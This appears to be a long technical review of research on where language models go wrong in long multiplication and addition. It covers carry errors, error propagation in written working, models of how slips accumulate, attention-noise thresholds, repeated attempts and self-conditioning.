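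Many other errors must start before the carry. The failed network Bai and colleagues studied ignored some of the factor digits that its middle digits depended on, so correct carries alone would not have fixed its answers. In Qwen3.5-2B, parity rules out a single off-by-one carry as the cause of nearly all the wrong tens digits. Carry errors may become more prominent once a model has learned to collect the right products in each column, as Satariyan's network had. No one has tested this directly by following one model as it improves.

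It is also unclear how far these findings apply to large models. The multiplication results come from small models that answered immediately, while the studies of frontier models covered only addition.

The addition results apply more directly when a model writes out long multiplication, because it has to add the partial products. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to solve 4×4 problems this way and identified close carries as one type of error. In their example, 9,872 + 86,380 comes out as 106,252 instead of 96,252 because the ten-thousands column, which totals 9, carries as if it totaled 10.

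Wu and colleagues then inserted false steps into training examples to teach models to correct themselves, and half of the false additions were close-carry errors. The researchers chose that proportion to get the best final accuracy from a test model, so it doesn't measure how often models make such errors.

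## Errors in written working

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues checked GPT-3 and GPT-4's written steps to find where the mistakes began. Newer studies of small models give more detail about which steps go wrong.

### A multiplication as a graph

Dziri and colleagues gave the models a fixed template for the schoolbook method. The model writes down a digit and a carry for each single-digit product, then adds all the rows in one final step. The researchers tried several templates, some short and some very detailed, and kept the one that gave the best results.

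For 48 × 39, the correct working is:

- 9 × 8 = 72 (write 2, carry 7)
- 9 × 4 + 7 = 43, so the first row is 432
- 3 × 8 = 24 (write 4, carry 2)
- 3 × 4 + 2 = 14, so the second row is 144, which counts as 1,440
- 432 + 1,440 = 1,872

A step's layer in the graph of this calculation is the length of the longest chain of calculations leading to it from the digits in the question. The graph's depth is the number of its last layer, and its width measures how many steps share a layer. A longer first factor makes the graph deeper because each row has a longer chain of carries, while a longer second factor mainly makes it wider by adding rows that don't depend on one another.

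The researchers compared each step a model wrote with the correct graph and sorted the steps into four classes. The examples in the table come from possible attempts at 48 × 39.

| Class | Inputs to the step | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Right, as are all earlier steps behind them | Right | 9 × 8 = 72 |
| Local error | Right | Wrong | 9 × 4 + 7 = 42, so the first row is 422 |
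| Propagation error | At least one wrong | Right | 422 + 1,440 = 1,862 |
| Restoration error | Right or wrong | Wrong, but gives the correct value | 422 + 1,440 = 1,872 |

### How errors spread

Dziri and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt, and to GPT-3 after extra training on written steps. For both models, almost all steps in the first layers were fully correct, but the share of fully correct steps fell sharply toward zero in later layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors.

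The researchers concluded that the models can carry out single steps, perhaps because they memorized them in training, but can't plan and combine several. The results don't clearly show a failure of planning, because a step counts as fully correct only if everything it depends on is correct. The share of fully correct steps therefore has to fall with depth if the model makes any lasting mistakes. One wrong carry at the start of a five-digit row can make the other four digits, the row and the final sum wrong, which counts as one local error and six propagation errors. A person who knew the method but made an occasional slip would produce a similar pattern.

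The definitions also limit the number of local errors, because a new mistake doesn't count as local if the step already has a wrong input. If a model writes 422 + 1,440 = 1,852, the input, the addition and the result are all wrong, and the step fits none of the four classes. Models may therefore make more new mistakes in the later layers than the local-error count includes.

Working in which the model leaves out a row, shifts one to the wrong place or multiplies by the wrong digit would be better evidence of a planning failure. The four classes don't separate these mistakes from ordinary arithmetic errors.

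### Training on written steps

Dziri and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million problems without written steps, then repeated the experiment with them. Problems with written steps take about 250 tokens each instead of 20, so the researchers covered only sizes up to three digits by two digits, a total of about 98,000 different problems.

GPT-3 again became almost perfect on new problems of the trained sizes but failed on larger ones. It also failed when the researchers split the problems by graph depth, graph width or the number of digits in the product instead of by the length of the factors.

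The researchers then extended the training to 40 passes through the data, at a cost of $40,000, to see whether GPT-3 would show "grokking", a sudden improvement on unfamiliar problems long after a network has mastered its training examples. Accuracy on larger problems did not improve. But the networks in the original grokking experiments went through their data thousands of times, as one reader of the paper pointed out online, so 40 passes can't rule out a much later improvement.

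Training on every size up to 5×5 would have removed the need to generalize to longer factors, but it was too expensive. The researchers estimated that four passes would cost $12 million without written steps and $700 million with them.

These failures show that GPT-3 had not learned a method that works at every length, but not which part of the method it lacked. The template identifies each digit by its place ("the digit in the tens place of 35"), and the factors in the training examples had at most three digits. A 4×2 problem therefore required the model to pick out a digit in the thousands place, which it had never done in this template. It could fail at that step even if it multiplied and carried correctly.

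Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, made finding the digit a separate step. Their working for 5847 × 2 begins by stating that digit 1 of 5847, counting from the right, is 7. The next steps are to multiply 7 by 2, add the carry, compare the total with 10 and write the resulting digit to the left of those already found. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on four skills separately (multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit and joining digits together) before combining them. They report that this kind of training significantly improves generalization. Because they changed several things at once, it isn't clear how much the separate step for finding digits contributed.

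### Right answers from wrong working

After training on written steps for problems up to 3-digit by 2-digit, GPT-3 got some 4-digit by 2-digit problems right. The working contained at least one error in 82.3% of those correct answers.

Dziri and colleagues see this as a sign of memorization. They suggest that the factors often appeared together with their product in GPT-3's original training text, but that the intermediate steps appeared less often. That seems unlikely for most 4×2 problems, because there are 810,000 of them and few people have reason to write down a product such as 5,847 × 63.

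GPT-3 could instead have calculated the product internally and written it on the last line, regardless of the steps above. GPT-4 got 75% to 80% of 4×2 problems right when Shen and colleagues asked only for the product, so a model of that period could solve many of them without writing out the full working. If GPT-3 did this, the written steps would not reliably show how it got its answer, but it would still have calculated the answer rather than recalled it.

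Some of the errors may have been harmless. In the template's working for 35 × 90, the model first multiplies both digits of 35 by 0. If it copied the 3 as a 4 here, the row would still be 0 and the product would still be right. The researchers also treated any step that did not appear in the correct graph as having a wrong value, so an unnecessary step could count as an error.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives similar examples from grade-school math problems. In one, the model adds the wrong quantity, but it and the right quantity are both 0, so every later value is correct. In another, an automatic checker rejects the working because the model used a symbol without defining it.

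A harmful error disappears from a multiplication only if a later step reaches the correct value by a wrong calculation, which is a restoration error. Dziri and colleagues imply that restoration errors were close to zero in multiplication. Either GPT-3 got few 4×2 problems right, so restoration errors were a tiny share of all steps, or many of the errors behind the 82.3% were harmless. Counting restoration errors in the correct answers alone would show which explanation holds.

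### Do models match fragments from training?

Dziri and colleagues suggested that models match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training. To test this, they took each step in a model's working, together with all the earlier steps it depended on, and counted how often that fragment appeared in the training data. Fragments from correct answers appeared significantly more often than fragments from wrong answers.

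Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined a match. They searched the training data, which contained only correct working, for fragments of the model's own working. A step such as 9 × 8 = 71 therefore has no match, and neither does any later step that depends on it. Wrong answers would have fewer matches even if the model followed the general procedure and made occasional slips.

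Differences in difficulty could produce the same correlation. Problems with zeros and repeated digits involve less work, and fragments of their working may also be more common. A fairer test would compare problems with similar digits, using the correct working for both solved and failed problems.

The results by length fit the fragment explanation, but they also fit others. Suppose 592 × 32 is a held-out problem. GPT-3's training would almost certainly have included both of its rows, 592 × 2 and 592 × 3, as parts of other problems. It would not have included any row from a 4×2 problem, such as 5,921 × 2. A model that only recalled rows would therefore solve 592 × 32 and fail on the 4×2 problem, but so would a model that had learned to multiply and carry only for factors of up to three digits.

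Researchers could tell these explanations apart by removing every problem containing 592 × 2 from the training data and testing whether the model could still write that row. Dziri and colleagues don't report such a test.

Even if GPT-3 did match fragments, transformers in general may not be limited to doing so. The small transformer that Bai and colleagues trained to predict running totals got 99% of 4×4 problems right after training on about one in a thousand of them, so it must have handled combinations of digits that were not in its training data.

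### Adding many numbers at once

Even with written steps, GPT-4's accuracy fell to zero on the largest problems. One reader found this hard to believe, because most educated people would get at least some five-digit by five-digit problems right on paper, and each step in the template looks easy. To fail every time, GPT-4 would have to make at least one elementary mistake in every problem.

Accuracy falls surprisingly sharply from 3×3 to 5×5 problems, even allowing for the extra steps. The template has 13 steps for a 3×3 problem and 31 for a 5×5 problem (25 single-digit products with their carries, five rows and one final sum). If all steps were equally likely to fail, GPT-4's 92% accuracy at 3×3 would imply an error rate of roughly 0.6% per step, while an accuracy of 1% at 5×5 would require roughly 14%.

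The reader tried to reproduce the result but found too little information about the prompts and no published record of GPT-4's outputs. No one seems to have published a reproduction since.

However, the steps differ in difficulty. The final step of a 5×5 problem adds five numbers without intermediate totals, while that of a 3×3 problem adds three. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's errors at carries grew quickly as the number of terms rose from four to five. GPT-4 could therefore get every single-digit product right and still usually fail at the sum. This explanation is incomplete, because some of GPT-4's errors appeared in the early steps of its working.

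Kasliwal (2026), in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, found this kind of failure in a much smaller network. It had six layers and about 10.6 million parameters, not counting those that represent its vocabulary. Its template splits both factors by decimal place, multiplies every pair of parts and adds all the products on one line. For 983 × 43, the network correctly wrote:

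- 900 × 40 = 36,000
- 900 × 3 = 2,700
- 80 × 40 = 3,200
- 80 × 3 = 240
- 3 × 40 = 120
- 3 × 3 = 9

It then gave the sum as 43,992. The correct total is 42,269.

According to Kasliwal, the network failed mainly at the final sum in the examples examined, though the paper gives no count of failures at each step. The best version of the network got 11.2% of 1,000 multiplications right, on problems no larger than three digits by two digits. It got 93.4% right when adding two numbers of up to three digits.

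Kasliwal argues that a six-layer network can't add so many terms in one step, and suggests adding them two at a time, starting with 36,000 + 2,700 = 38,700 and then 38,700 + 3,200 = 41,900. But the size of the numbers may matter as much as how many there are. The network was trained on standalone additions only of numbers with up to three digits, and it got all 486 test additions of four-digit numbers wrong. Even the first addition in the suggested method includes a five-digit number.

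The experiment has other weaknesses. Kasliwal trained each version only once and sampled the network's tokens with some randomness, which can add errors to long working. The tokenizer also split four-digit numbers irregularly, which may have contributed to the failure on longer additions.

### The first mistake in four-digit problems

Wu and colleagues trained models on correct working, using a template that adds the partial products two at a time. For 1,234 × 5,678, the model writes four partial products and then three additions. After this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got 92% of problems with two four-digit numbers right, but the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 got only 2%. Adding in pairs therefore isn't enough to make every small model accurate.

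The researchers examined the mistakes of two trained models and wrote a program to imitate those mistakes. The table shows the six types of artificial mistake, with examples based on an addition from the problem above, 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252. The last two columns give the share of artificial mistakes of each type.

| Type of mistake | Example of a wrong result | In additions (%) | In other steps (%) |
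|---|---|---|---|
| Carry added or missed where a column totals 9 or 10 | 106,252 | 50 | 0 |
| Result off by up to 10 | 96,255 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Result off by up to 100 | 96,318 | 2.5 | 5 |
| One digit replaced by any other | 96,752 | 12.5 | 25 |
| One digit changed by 1 or 2 | 96,452 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Two neighboring digits replaced | 91,752 | 20 | 40 |

The researchers then checked how well the program imitated real mistakes. They collected 100 pieces of working with errors from a trained model, cut each one off just before its first wrong step, and had the program generate 10,000 artificial mistakes for that step. These included the model's exact mistake in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. The first mistake was therefore nearly always a slightly altered version of the correct result.

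The same test gives a rough estimate of how many first mistakes were carry errors. In about 70% of cases for Qwen2.5-Math, more than 15% of the artificial mistakes matched the model's mistake exactly. Only carry errors can be that common, because the other types are spread over many possible results, each making up at most a few percent. If an addition has one column that totals 9 or 10, half of its artificial mistakes will be the same carry error, and if it has two such columns, each of the two carry errors will make up a quarter.

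At least about 70% of Qwen2.5-Math's first mistakes were therefore carry errors made while adding rows. The figure for Gemma 3 is 30%. This estimate comes from the models' own mistakes, unlike the 50% in the table. It also suggests that the close-carry errors Bie and colleagues found in plain addition can be a major cause of wrong products when a model writes out its steps.

### Training on planted mistakes

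Wu and colleagues built the program to teach models to correct themselves. They left 80% of the training examples unchanged and inserted one to four mistakes in each of the others. They followed each mistake with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The training rewarded the model for predicting the sentence and the correction, but not for predicting the mistake.

This raised accuracy on 4×4 problems by less than five percentage points in all three models. To find out why, the researchers gave the models unfinished working that ended with an error and let them continue. They planted some of the errors and took others from a version of the same model trained only on correct working.

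Qwen2.5-Math recognized every planted error and corrected 99% of them, but it recognized only 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. Gemma 3's recognition rate fell from 83% for planted errors to 20% for natural ones. The natural errors looked much like the planted ones, so unfamiliar kinds of mistake can't explain the difference.

When Qwen2.5-Math failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step in 25% of cases, sometimes immediately after writing that it had made a mistake. Wu and colleagues suggest that the wrong result was still the model's most likely output, so recalculating produced it again. Natural errors occur on steps the model has already got wrong, whereas the program placed planted errors at random, many of them on steps the model would normally get right.

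Repeating a calculation is therefore an unreliable way for these models to check it. A different method might work better, such as comparing remainders after division by 9, though this would miss any error that is a multiple of 9.

Reasoning models may be better at correcting themselves because companies usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its own attempts reach correct results. The model therefore practices on its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues consider this a likely reason that reinforcement learning works, but they did not train a model that way for comparison.

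### Reasoning models

No published study seems to show where reasoning models make their first error in long multiplication. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* compares the length of R1's working with its final accuracy on multiplication problems but does not sort the errors by step.

The closest available analysis concerns subtraction. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a program that displays a model's reasoning as a graph and marks steps that depend on earlier errors. One user traced a wrong answer to a borrowing error, in which the model wrote that it was borrowing one from the thousands but did not reduce the thousands digit. This is a single case, but checking only final answers would miss this kind of mistake.

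Copying may also cause errors in long working, because the model has to retrieve rows it may have written thousands of tokens earlier. In a test unrelated to multiplication, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* asked R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten competition math problems and then repeat the fact. R1 skipped the first instruction in 30% of the 50 attempts. In the others, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time. Copying digits may be easier or harder than recalling a fact, so the result doesn't give an error rate for multiplication.

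The four classes of step would also need changes before researchers could apply them to reasoning models, which often calculate the same product several times and discard some of the results. The first wrong step may not affect the answer, so researchers would have to identify which attempt the model used and look for the first error in that attempt.

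## Do the errors behave like independent slips?

If a model follows the multiplication procedure and makes only occasional mistakes, its accuracy should fall with operand length along a particular curve. Final scores are enough to check this, even for reasoning models, although nobody seems to have located their first mistakes.

### The curve that independent slips predict

If each step fails independently with the same small probability p, and a single failure spoils the answer, then for N steps

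accuracy = (1−p)^N

An n×n problem has n² single-digit products, and the carries and additions grow at about the same rate. Taking N = n² and then logarithms gives

ln(accuracy) = n² × ln(1−p)

Since ln(1−p) is a fixed negative number, a plot of the logarithm of accuracy against n² should be a straight line. Counting two or three steps per product would change the estimate of p but leave the line straight.

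The predicted fall is gradual. Doubling the operand length quadruples n², which raises accuracy to the fourth power. A model that gets 90% of 5×5 problems right should get 66% at 10×10 and 19% at 20×20. Accuracy should fall from 90% to 10% when the operands become 4.7 times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model completes with a given success rate s:

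number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1−p)

A model that makes an error on 1% of steps gets through 69 steps without an error about half the time, and one that makes an error on 0.1% gets through 693. In multiplication, those step counts correspond to operands of about 8 and 26 digits. Making a model ten times as reliable per step only about triples the length of the numbers it can multiply.

### GPT-4's accuracy falls too fast

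GPT-4's 59% accuracy on 3×3 multiplication implies a slip rate of 5.7% per product. The table compares the predictions from that rate with GPT-4's measured accuracy. The predictions are calculated from scores published by Dziri and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, but neither paper reports them.

| Operand length | Products | Predicted accuracy (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Slip rate needed to match (%) |
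|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 79 | 98 | 0.5 |
| 3×3 | 9 | 59 (fitted) | 59 | 5.7 |
| 4×4 | 16 | 39 | 4 to 5 | 17 to 18 |
| 5×5 | 25 | 23 | 0 | About 17 or more |

No single slip rate fits all four lengths. Sampling error is too small to explain the gap, because with 500 problems per size, the 4×4 prediction could reasonably range only from about 35% to 44%.

Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the steeper drop either. If some problems have a higher slip rate than others, average accuracy should fall more slowly with length, because the easier problems remain solvable. As long as the mix of easy and hard problems stays the same, the formula predicts an accuracy of at least 39% at 4×4.

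This is still a weak test of the independent-slip hypothesis, because GPT-4 probably wrote few or no steps. A network that answers at once may have too little computation to work out all the products, in which case it does not carry out n² separate steps. The poor fit shows that GPT-4's direct answers did not come from n² equally reliable steps, but it is little evidence of how often GPT-4 would slip if it wrote out each step.

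DeepSeek-R1 is a better test because it writes out long working. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, it got all 240 answers right at 6×6, so its true error rate there was probably at most about 1.2%. At that rate, independent slips would leave it at least 94% accurate at 13×13, but it almost always failed beyond 12×12. The token limit may explain some of those failures, but it is less likely to explain the mixed results that began at 7×7, where the formula predicts at least 98% accuracy.

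### Two propositions about accumulating errors

Dziri and colleagues proved two propositions about how errors accumulate. According to their formulas and proofs, the probability of error rises toward a limit as tasks get longer, and this limit is close to 1 if models rarely recover from mistakes. In their informal statements of the propositions, they mistakenly wrote that the probability of error "decreases exponentially".

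One proposition covers separate calculations whose results the model combines at the end, such as the rows of a long multiplication. Suppose each of n rows is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, and the model always adds the rows correctly. Let c be the highest probability that a set of rows containing an error still adds up to the right product. Then

accuracy ≤ (1−ε)^n + c × [1 − (1−ε)^n]

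If 5% of rows are wrong and c is negligible, accuracy is 77% with five rows and 36% with twenty.

The other proposition covers a chain in which each step uses the result of the previous one, such as the digits and carries within a row. Here ε is the chance of making a mistake when everything so far is right, and c is the highest chance of returning to the right result after a mistake. If sₙ is the probability of being right after n steps, then

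sₙ ≤ (1−ε) × sₙ₋₁ + c × (1−sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers cases that were right and stayed right, and the second covers recoveries. As the chain gets longer, the upper bound on accuracy approaches c/(c+ε).

When a model can't recover from an error, the two propositions together give the formula for independent slips. A row of n digits is correct with probability (1−p)^n, so n rows are all correct with probability (1−p)^(n²). The same argument applies to anyone or anything that makes errors when calculating, including a person with a pencil, so it doesn't identify a weakness specific to transformers. It also predicts the gradual curve, so it doesn't explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell so steeply.

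The independence assumption is doubtful for multiplication because every row uses the same first factor. A model whose only fault is getting 592 × 7 wrong would fail more often as the number multiplied by 592 gets longer, but it would get every problem with a different first factor right. Dziri and colleagues conclude that one such fault is enough to drive accuracy to zero on long problems, but this holds only if errors in different rows are independent.

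The assumption about recovery is doubtful for models that check their work. Dziri and colleagues treat recovery as luck, the small chance that a wrong input leads to the right output. That is reasonable for a model that writes each step once, but a reasoning model can return to a step and redo it. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps and has a 9% chance at every later step of repairing any damage, its accuracy falls toward 0.09/(0.01 + 0.09), or 90%, as the calculation gets longer, but never below that.

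The benefit depends on repeated chances to find a mistake. If a model with a 1% slip rate checks each step only once and catches 40% of its mistakes, the rate drops to 0.6%, but its accuracy still falls exponentially.

### Small errors that cross a threshold

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) offers a different explanation for the steep fall, based on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token counts. A step in long multiplication depends on only a few digits, but the network also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones, and these small errors add up as the text gets longer.

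At the end of each round of computation, the network outputs the token closest to its internal result. This removes small errors completely, much as rounding turns 6.9 or 7.2 into 7. Once the accumulated error crosses a threshold, a wrong token becomes the closest one.

Raju and Netrapalli turn this idea into a formula for accuracy with two adjustable parameters, r and q:

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

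Here c is the length of the task, such as the number of digits. The function γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula gives the probability that the largest error in an answer stays below the threshold. It assumes that this error has q independent parts, each normally distributed with a spread proportional to c.

- The parameter r measures the noise. The average squared error, divided by the square of the threshold, is rc², so a typical error reaches the threshold when c = 1/√r.
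- The parameter q is the number of directions in which the error can push the result. Raju and Netrapalli interpret it as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. A larger q makes the drop in accuracy steeper.

The experiments tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning switched on, using about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 problems per length. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a series of simple linear formulas, a problem about choosing non-adjacent numbers, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication.

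The models had to multiply 7,869 by numbers of varying length. The prompt told them to write one partial product per digit of the shorter number and then add the four results. The table gives accuracies calculated from the paper's fitted values of r and q. The last column is for a different prompt, explained below.

| Digits in the longer number | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Flash with polynomial prompt (%) |
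|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95 | >99 | >99 | >99 |
| 8 | 48 | 53 | 92 | >99 |
| 12 | 22 | 14 | 51 | 89 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 23 | 60 |

With one factor fixed at four digits, the number of single-digit products grows in proportion to c, the length of the other factor, rather than c². If Pro gets 92% right at 8 digits, independent slips would give 85% at 16 digits, compared with 23% on the fitted curve. At very long lengths, independent slips would give lower accuracy than the fitted curve, because their accuracy falls exponentially while the curve falls more slowly, like 1/c^q.

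These figures don't apply directly to n×n problems. The working for those problems grows with n², so accumulated noise could make accuracy fall even faster, but Raju and Netrapalli did not test this.

### How well the threshold formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli report good fits for multiplication with all three models. Across all tasks and models, predicted accuracy typically differed from measured accuracy by about 0.7 times the size of the 95% confidence interval (the mean squared ratio was 0.49).

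They say that a formula with a constant error rate per output token "does not fit the empirical data well", but they give no figures for that comparison. Their formula is also easier to fit to the data because it has two adjustable parameters, while the constant-rate formula has one. Other S-shaped curves with two parameters might fit just as well.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. To test this, they told it to split the numbers into lists of digits, reverse and pair the lists, add each pair and then handle the carries. They left out the word "addition" so that Pro would not use methods it already knew. The formula then fitted, which supports their explanation. The formula was also off for Flash on list reversal, though by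 less, overestimating its accuracy on short lists.

The interpretation of q as the number of competing tokens is less certain than the fit. On the series of linear formulas, q was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although the same wrong answers were available to both models. For Pro on addition by the prescribed method, q was 0.56, but a count of competing tokens should be at least one.

The fits also leave open whether the small errors inside the network are independent. If they are, their combined spread should grow with √c, and if they all push in the same direction, it should grow with c. Both versions fitted about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli chose the version with c because it gave smaller values of q that were easier to interpret. Their results count against whole steps failing independently, but not against the small errors within those steps being independent.

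### Why a sharp drop need not mean that reasoning collapsed

In the threshold model, the method does not change at the length where accuracy drops. For Pro's multiplications, the typical error is about 71% of the threshold at 8 digits and 107% at 12. The noise grows by only half between those lengths, but accuracy falls from 92% to 51% because noise below the threshold has almost no visible effect.

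Raju and Netrapalli offer this as an alternative to the view of Shojaee and colleagues (2025) that reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. Their main evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three towers, one disk at a time. Their prompt gave an explicit rule for finding each move, so the models didn't have to work out a strategy. Accuracy still dropped sharply on long sequences of moves, and the formula fitted the drop.

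However, a model may not follow a rule in its prompt to the end. Raju and Netrapalli scored only final answers, and a model that stopped following the rule after 8 digits on some problems and after 14 on others could produce a similar S-shaped curve. The fit shows that accuracy can drop sharply without a change of method, but telling whether the method changed requires checking the model's working.

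The threshold model also suggests that labeling each digit could reduce errors by making the digits easier for the network to find. Raju and Netrapalli had Flash write both numbers as polynomials, in which each power of x labels a decimal place. For 34 × 25, the number 34 becomes 3x + 4 and 25 becomes 2x + 5. Their product is 6x² + 23x + 20, and carrying from right to left turns the coefficients into the digits of 850.

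Flash did better with this prompt than Pro did with the ordinary one. The length at which a typical error reaches the threshold rose from about 7 digits to 16. Besides adding labels, the new prompt replaced the addition of long rows with separate column sums and told the model to check carefully that it had not dropped or repeated any digits. Either of the last two changes could have helped, so the improvement is only modest evidence for the attention-noise explanation.

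### Repeated attempts at the same problem

A score based on one attempt per problem can't show whether a model fails at random or always fails on the same problems. If every attempt succeeds with probability a, the share of problems still unsolved after R attempts should be (1−a)^R. At a = 10%, 3% remain unsolved after 32 attempts. At a = 1%, 72% remain, so when success is rare, a model that fails at random can look as if it can never solve most of the problems.

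*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* reports such a test on eight reasoning models, including four small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The researchers gave each model addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and base 7, with operands of one to ten digits. Base 7 uses the digits 0 to 6 and carries at seven. The procedure is otherwise the same as in base 10, but the sums and products are less familiar. Each model received 50 problems for each combination of base, operation and length.

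In base 10, every model solved every addition problem at least once in 32 attempts, at all ten lengths. Base 7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks. On average, 40% of its problems remained unsolved, and in 33 of the 80 combinations of model and length, more than half were unsolved. Across all four tasks, 235 of the 320 combinations had no unsolved problems.

The table gives some of the base 7 results.

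| Model | Operation | Digits | Right on first attempt (%) | Unsolved after 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Addition | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Multiplication | 3 | – | 6 |
| R1-Distill 7B | Multiplication | 4 | 0 | 74 |
| R1-Distill 14B | Multiplication | 6 | 14 | 16 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Multiplication | 7 to 10 | 0 | 100 |

Independent slips could explain why the 7B model's share of unsolved problems jumps from 6% at three digits to 74% at four, even though the jump looks like a sudden limit. If all the three-digit problems are equally hard for the model, leaving 6% unsolved implies an 8.4% chance of success per attempt. The formula for independent slips then gives a 1.2% chance at four digits, which would leave about 67% unsolved. With 50 problems, the difference between 67% and 74% could easily be chance.

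The 14B model's result fits random failure less well. If the model had a 14% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, fewer than 1% of problems should remain unsolved, but 16% did. Some six-digit problems may therefore be much harder for it than others. However, the 14% comes from only 7 problems solved out of 50. If the true rate were 6%, random failure would leave 14% unsolved, close to the observed 16%.

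The researchers also fitted a curve that divides the problems into two groups:

share unsolved after R attempts ≈ w × g^R + (1−w) × b^R

A share w of the problems fails with probability g on each attempt, and the rest fail with a probability b close to 1. Repeated attempts soon solve the problems in the first group but hardly ever those in the second. When more than 10% of problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts, the second group was roughly as large as the set of unsolved problems.

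If all problems of one length had the same chance of success, a single term would fit the curve. But a continuous range of difficulty would also bend the curve, so the fit doesn't prove that there are two kinds of problem. The researchers caution that a problem left unsolved after 32 attempts may still be solvable for the model. If b is even slightly below 1, the fitted curve eventually reaches zero.

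The token limit could also make some problems fail on every attempt, because a problem that always needs more tokens than the limit will fail even if the model makes no mistakes. Each attempt could use at most 10,240 tokens, and base 7 multiplications used 7,391 on average, so some attempts probably ran out.

In short base 7 multiplications, GPT-OSS-120B's share of unsolved problems did not rise steadily with length, which independent slips explain poorly whatever their rate. If slips were the only source of error, extra steps would never make a problem easier, so something else must have affected the shorter problems, unless the irregularity was chance.

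### Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's error rate stays constant over a long calculation. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a value from −99 to 99. On each turn of a conversation, the model received a word and had to add its value to a running total. This task needs no planning, and every turn repeats the same kind of step.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell on later turns. Within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new value properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The decline therefore means the models made new mistakes more often, not that they carried old ones forward.

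The cause could be the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes it contained. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy on turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

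Larger models lost less accuracy as length increased. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. But errors planted in the history still lowered their accuracy, so one error makes another more likely in these models.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning on each turn didn't refer to their previous answers, and the conversation did not retain the reasoning from earlier turns. The result may not hold for long multiplication, where a reasoning model does all its working in one continuous text that includes its earlier mistakes. Training that rewards correct final answers may also have made these models less likely to imitate their own mistakes, and that benefit could carry over to long multiplication.

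Sinha and colleagues also measured how many values reasoning models could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The counts were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If slips were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Each step involved looking up and adding a two-digit number, which differs from the steps in long multiplication, so this rate can't be used to predict GPT-5's accuracy on multiplication.

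Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, violates the independence assumption, but it can't by itself explain why exact-match accuracy falls so steeply. One uncorrected mistake already makes the answer wrong, so further mistakes don't change the score. They matter more for digit-by-digit scores, and for models that might otherwise have found and repaired the first mistake.

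Exact-match accuracy falls faster than (1−p)^N only if the first mistake becomes more likely per step as the problem gets longer. Sinha and colleagues found such a decline in per-step accuracy with error-free histories, and the accumulating noise proposed by Raju and Netrapalli would have the same effect. Bie and colleagues found a roughly constant risk at each close carry within long additions, but the risk could be constant within each problem and still be higher in longer ones.

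## Do models stop carrying out the procedure?

A model's first mistake can become more likely in longer problems because noise builds up or because the model has stopped carrying out the steps (abandonment). A sudden drop in accuracy is weak evidence for abandonment, since Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula produces such a drop even when the method stays the same. Better evidence has to come from the steps the model writes out.

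### What abandonment predicts

If a model carries out every step and makes occasional slips, its working should get longer as the numbers do. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers should take about four times as much working as multiplying two 5-digit numbers, or more if the model also checks the result. A slip that drops a row would shorten the working a little, but hardly to less than a much easier problem needs. If the model abandons the procedure, its working can get shorter as the numbers get longer.

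A model that abandons the procedure also leaves out steps. Multiplying two 10-digit numbers row by row should produce ten partial products. A model that makes a slip still writes all ten, with a wrong digit in one of them, but a model that abandons the procedure might write six and then give an answer.

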